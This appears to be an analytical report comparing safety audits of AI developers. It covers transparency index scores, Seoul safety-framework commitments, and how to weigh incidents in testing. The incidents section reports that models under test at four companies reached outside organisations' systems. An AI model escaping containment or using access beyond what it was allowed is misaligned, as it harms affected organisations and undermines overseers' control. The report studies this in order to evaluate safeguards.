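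One indicator can be confirmed by a source outside the companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because both had signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute that let it examine their models. The institute, as a party to the agreements, can confirm that they exist. Like most of the tests of models, this indicator favours Anthropic and OpenAI over Google and Meta without separating the top two.

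### Openness about the models

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much 13 companies disclose about their foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The index has 100 indicators worth one point each, of which 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does after release.

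Few of the indicators are about safety. A company can earn points by naming its computing provider or disclosing how much water it used in training. The index also does not measure whether a practice is good, so a company can earn a point for disclosing its risk thresholds even if they are far too high.

The table compares the seven companies' transparency scores with their order in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), published the same month. The scores for Alibaba and xAI come from Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and the rest come from AIgazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops*. The scores are consistent with the averages that Wan and colleagues report.

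| Company | Transparency score | Rank of 13 | Sent in its own report | Order in the AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 4 | No | 1 |
| Google | 41 | 5 | Yes | 3 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 | Yes | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 8 | No | 6 |
| Meta | 31 | 9 | Yes | 5 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 10 | No | 7 |
| xAI | 14 | 12= | No | 4 |

IBM came first with 95, followed by two other companies that sell mainly to businesses. The five companies that all three safety ratings cover rank in the same order as on AI Lab Watch in July 2025: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. A random order would match it 1 time in 120. For the seven companies in the table, the rank correlation with the AI Safety Index is 0.71, which random orders would reach about 4% of the time.

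Most of the disagreement between the two indices concerns xAI. Wan and colleagues scored it on Grok 3, whose missing model card had already lowered xAI's ratings in the summer AI Safety Index and on AI Lab Watch. The same omission partly explains xAI's last place for transparency, whereas the winter panel had newer disclosures to consider.

Anthropic led the other frontier developers even though it did not send the researchers the report they had requested on its practices. Seven companies did report, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, and they averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the six that did not. For those six, the researchers searched public documents themselves, with help from an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude. Using Claude is unlikely to have favoured Anthropic much, because the researchers checked the agent's findings and used the same agent for all six companies.

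Anthropic satisfied all but two of the indicators that OpenAI satisfied, and 13 that OpenAI did not. One of the two was for a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding flaws. Wang and colleagues had given Anthropic full marks for that, but the Transparency Index requires a public programme that covers the model in question, so results on such points can depend as much on an indicator's wording as on what the company does.

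The Chinese developers' low ranking only partly holds here. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored below Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but well above xAI, and DeepSeek was almost level with Meta. DeepSeek trailed OpenAI by only 3 points out of 100, compared with 1.29 grade points in the winter AI Safety Index. Both Chinese companies get some credit for openness because they release model weights. One of the researchers also read their documents in Chinese, so the language barrier that worried the Future of Life Institute should have mattered less. The researchers left out Z.ai, which did not respond to them.

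Meta's earlier scores suggest that the safety ratings don't simply reward companies for publishing a lot. The changes that Wan and colleagues report imply that Meta scored 60 for transparency in May 2024, ahead of Anthropic with 51, OpenAI with 49 and Google with 47. That year, the AI Safety Index panel ranked Meta last of six, and SaferAI called its risk management very weak. The ratings could still be measuring openness about safety in particular, since much of Meta's credit for transparency came from releasing its models and describing how it built them.

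The 2025 edition does not show how far Meta's openness declined after that. Meta's score fell by 29 points, but 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged.

### Frameworks promised in Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework, and four more have since joined them. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published one, according to METR's list.

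| | Framework on METR's list | No framework on METR's list |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai |
| Joined later | Magic, NVIDIA | Two companies |

The leading developers' position had changed little by July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were publishing and updating frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. It does not include Z.ai or Mistral, the other two signatories among the nine companies it graded, in this group. The institute also concluded that the frameworks have "weak teeth".

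The five companies covered by all three ratings have kept this promise, so it cannot be used to rank them against each other. But it distinguishes them from Z.ai and Mistral, which ranked fifth and ninth of nine in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index.

METR checked the developers' frameworks for nine common elements, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and plans for protecting model weights. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all nine. xAI's lacked conditions for halting development, a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during tests, and a timetable for testing. This supports xAI's last place among the five but does not establish an order among the other four. METR recorded only whether each element was present, and it made the comparison before Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026.

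A developer can be open in general without publishing a safety framework. IBM has the highest score in the history of the Transparency Index, but METR's list contains no framework from it. This may be because IBM does not consider its models powerful enough to need one, although it did sign the commitment.

Counting kept promises can also favour companies that promise less. METR counted Z.ai as not having kept the Seoul commitment, whereas DeepSeek and Alibaba had made no such commitment. A company can avoid breaking a promise by withdrawing it. Axios described the system of voluntary commitments as beginning to erode before governments had built a durable replacement. An audit of current promises alone would miss that erosion, or even give companies better scores for withdrawing promises.

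### Incidents during testing

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each acknowledged that models under test had reached outside organisations' systems. Such incidents are evidence of what a company's safeguards did, which no policy document can provide. But the number of known incidents is a poor basis for ranking companies, because it depends on much more than how safe each company is:

expected number of known incidents = N × p × d × r

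Here N is the number of tests in which a model could reach an outside system, p is the chance that it does so in any one test, d is the chance that somebody notices, and r is the chance that the incident then becomes public. Only p directly measures how often containment fails, and p also depends on the model's capability and the task it is given.

Suppose one company runs 10,000 such tests with a p of 0.1%. Ten incidents occur, and the company notices eight and reports them all. A second company runs 2,000 tests with a p of 0.5%. It also has ten incidents, but notices only two and reports one. The second company's tests are five times as likely to go wrong, yet the public knows of eight incidents at the first company and one at the second.

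The number of incidents also depends on how a company tests its models. Realistic hacking tasks, with real tools and long running times, create more opportunities for an incident than multiple-choice questions do. A company that hardly tests for hacking will have a clean record during testing and may discover the danger only after release. Companies may also count incidents differently. If one setup mistake affects hundreds of test runs, one company might report a single incident and another might report hundreds.

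The four companies that acknowledged incidents are also the top four in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index. Penalizing companies for the incidents they acknowledge would tend to reverse that order and encourage them to stop looking for incidents or stop disclosing them. The Transparency Index instead encourages disclosure, with one indicator for major security incidents and another for misuse.

Comparing incident rates would be fairer than comparing counts, but that would require every company to use the same definition of an incident and publish how many tests it ran. Until then, individual incidents are more informative than totals. An investigator can ask how long a company took to notice an incident, whether it promptly warned the affected organisation, and whether the safeguards it had described were in place.

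### What each audit depends on

The 2023 policy review and most of the White House study have the same weakness as SaferAI's current ratings, because they also judged companies by what the companies had written about themselves. The White House study's strongest indicators are the ones outsiders can check, such as whether a company published its test results or signed an agreement with a government institute.

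Relying on company documents is less of a problem for the Transparency Index, because it aims to measure disclosure. METR's list also needs only the documents, because it records who has published a framework. Neither assesses whether companies do what they describe. The summer 2026 panel had particular doubts about whether Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do, and the Future of Life Institute considered these companies' stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

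Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the Transparency Index, and the first edition of the index inspired the White House study's method. The two studies' agreement about Anthropic, Google and Meta is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected teams would be.

Incidents offer the best chance to assess a developer without relying on its own documents, because the organisation whose systems a model accessed may have its own records. Its staff may notice the intrusion before the developer does, and an outside investigator can compare the two accounts. But the developer usually controls the records of what its model was doing and why, so a full investigation still needs the developer's cooperation.
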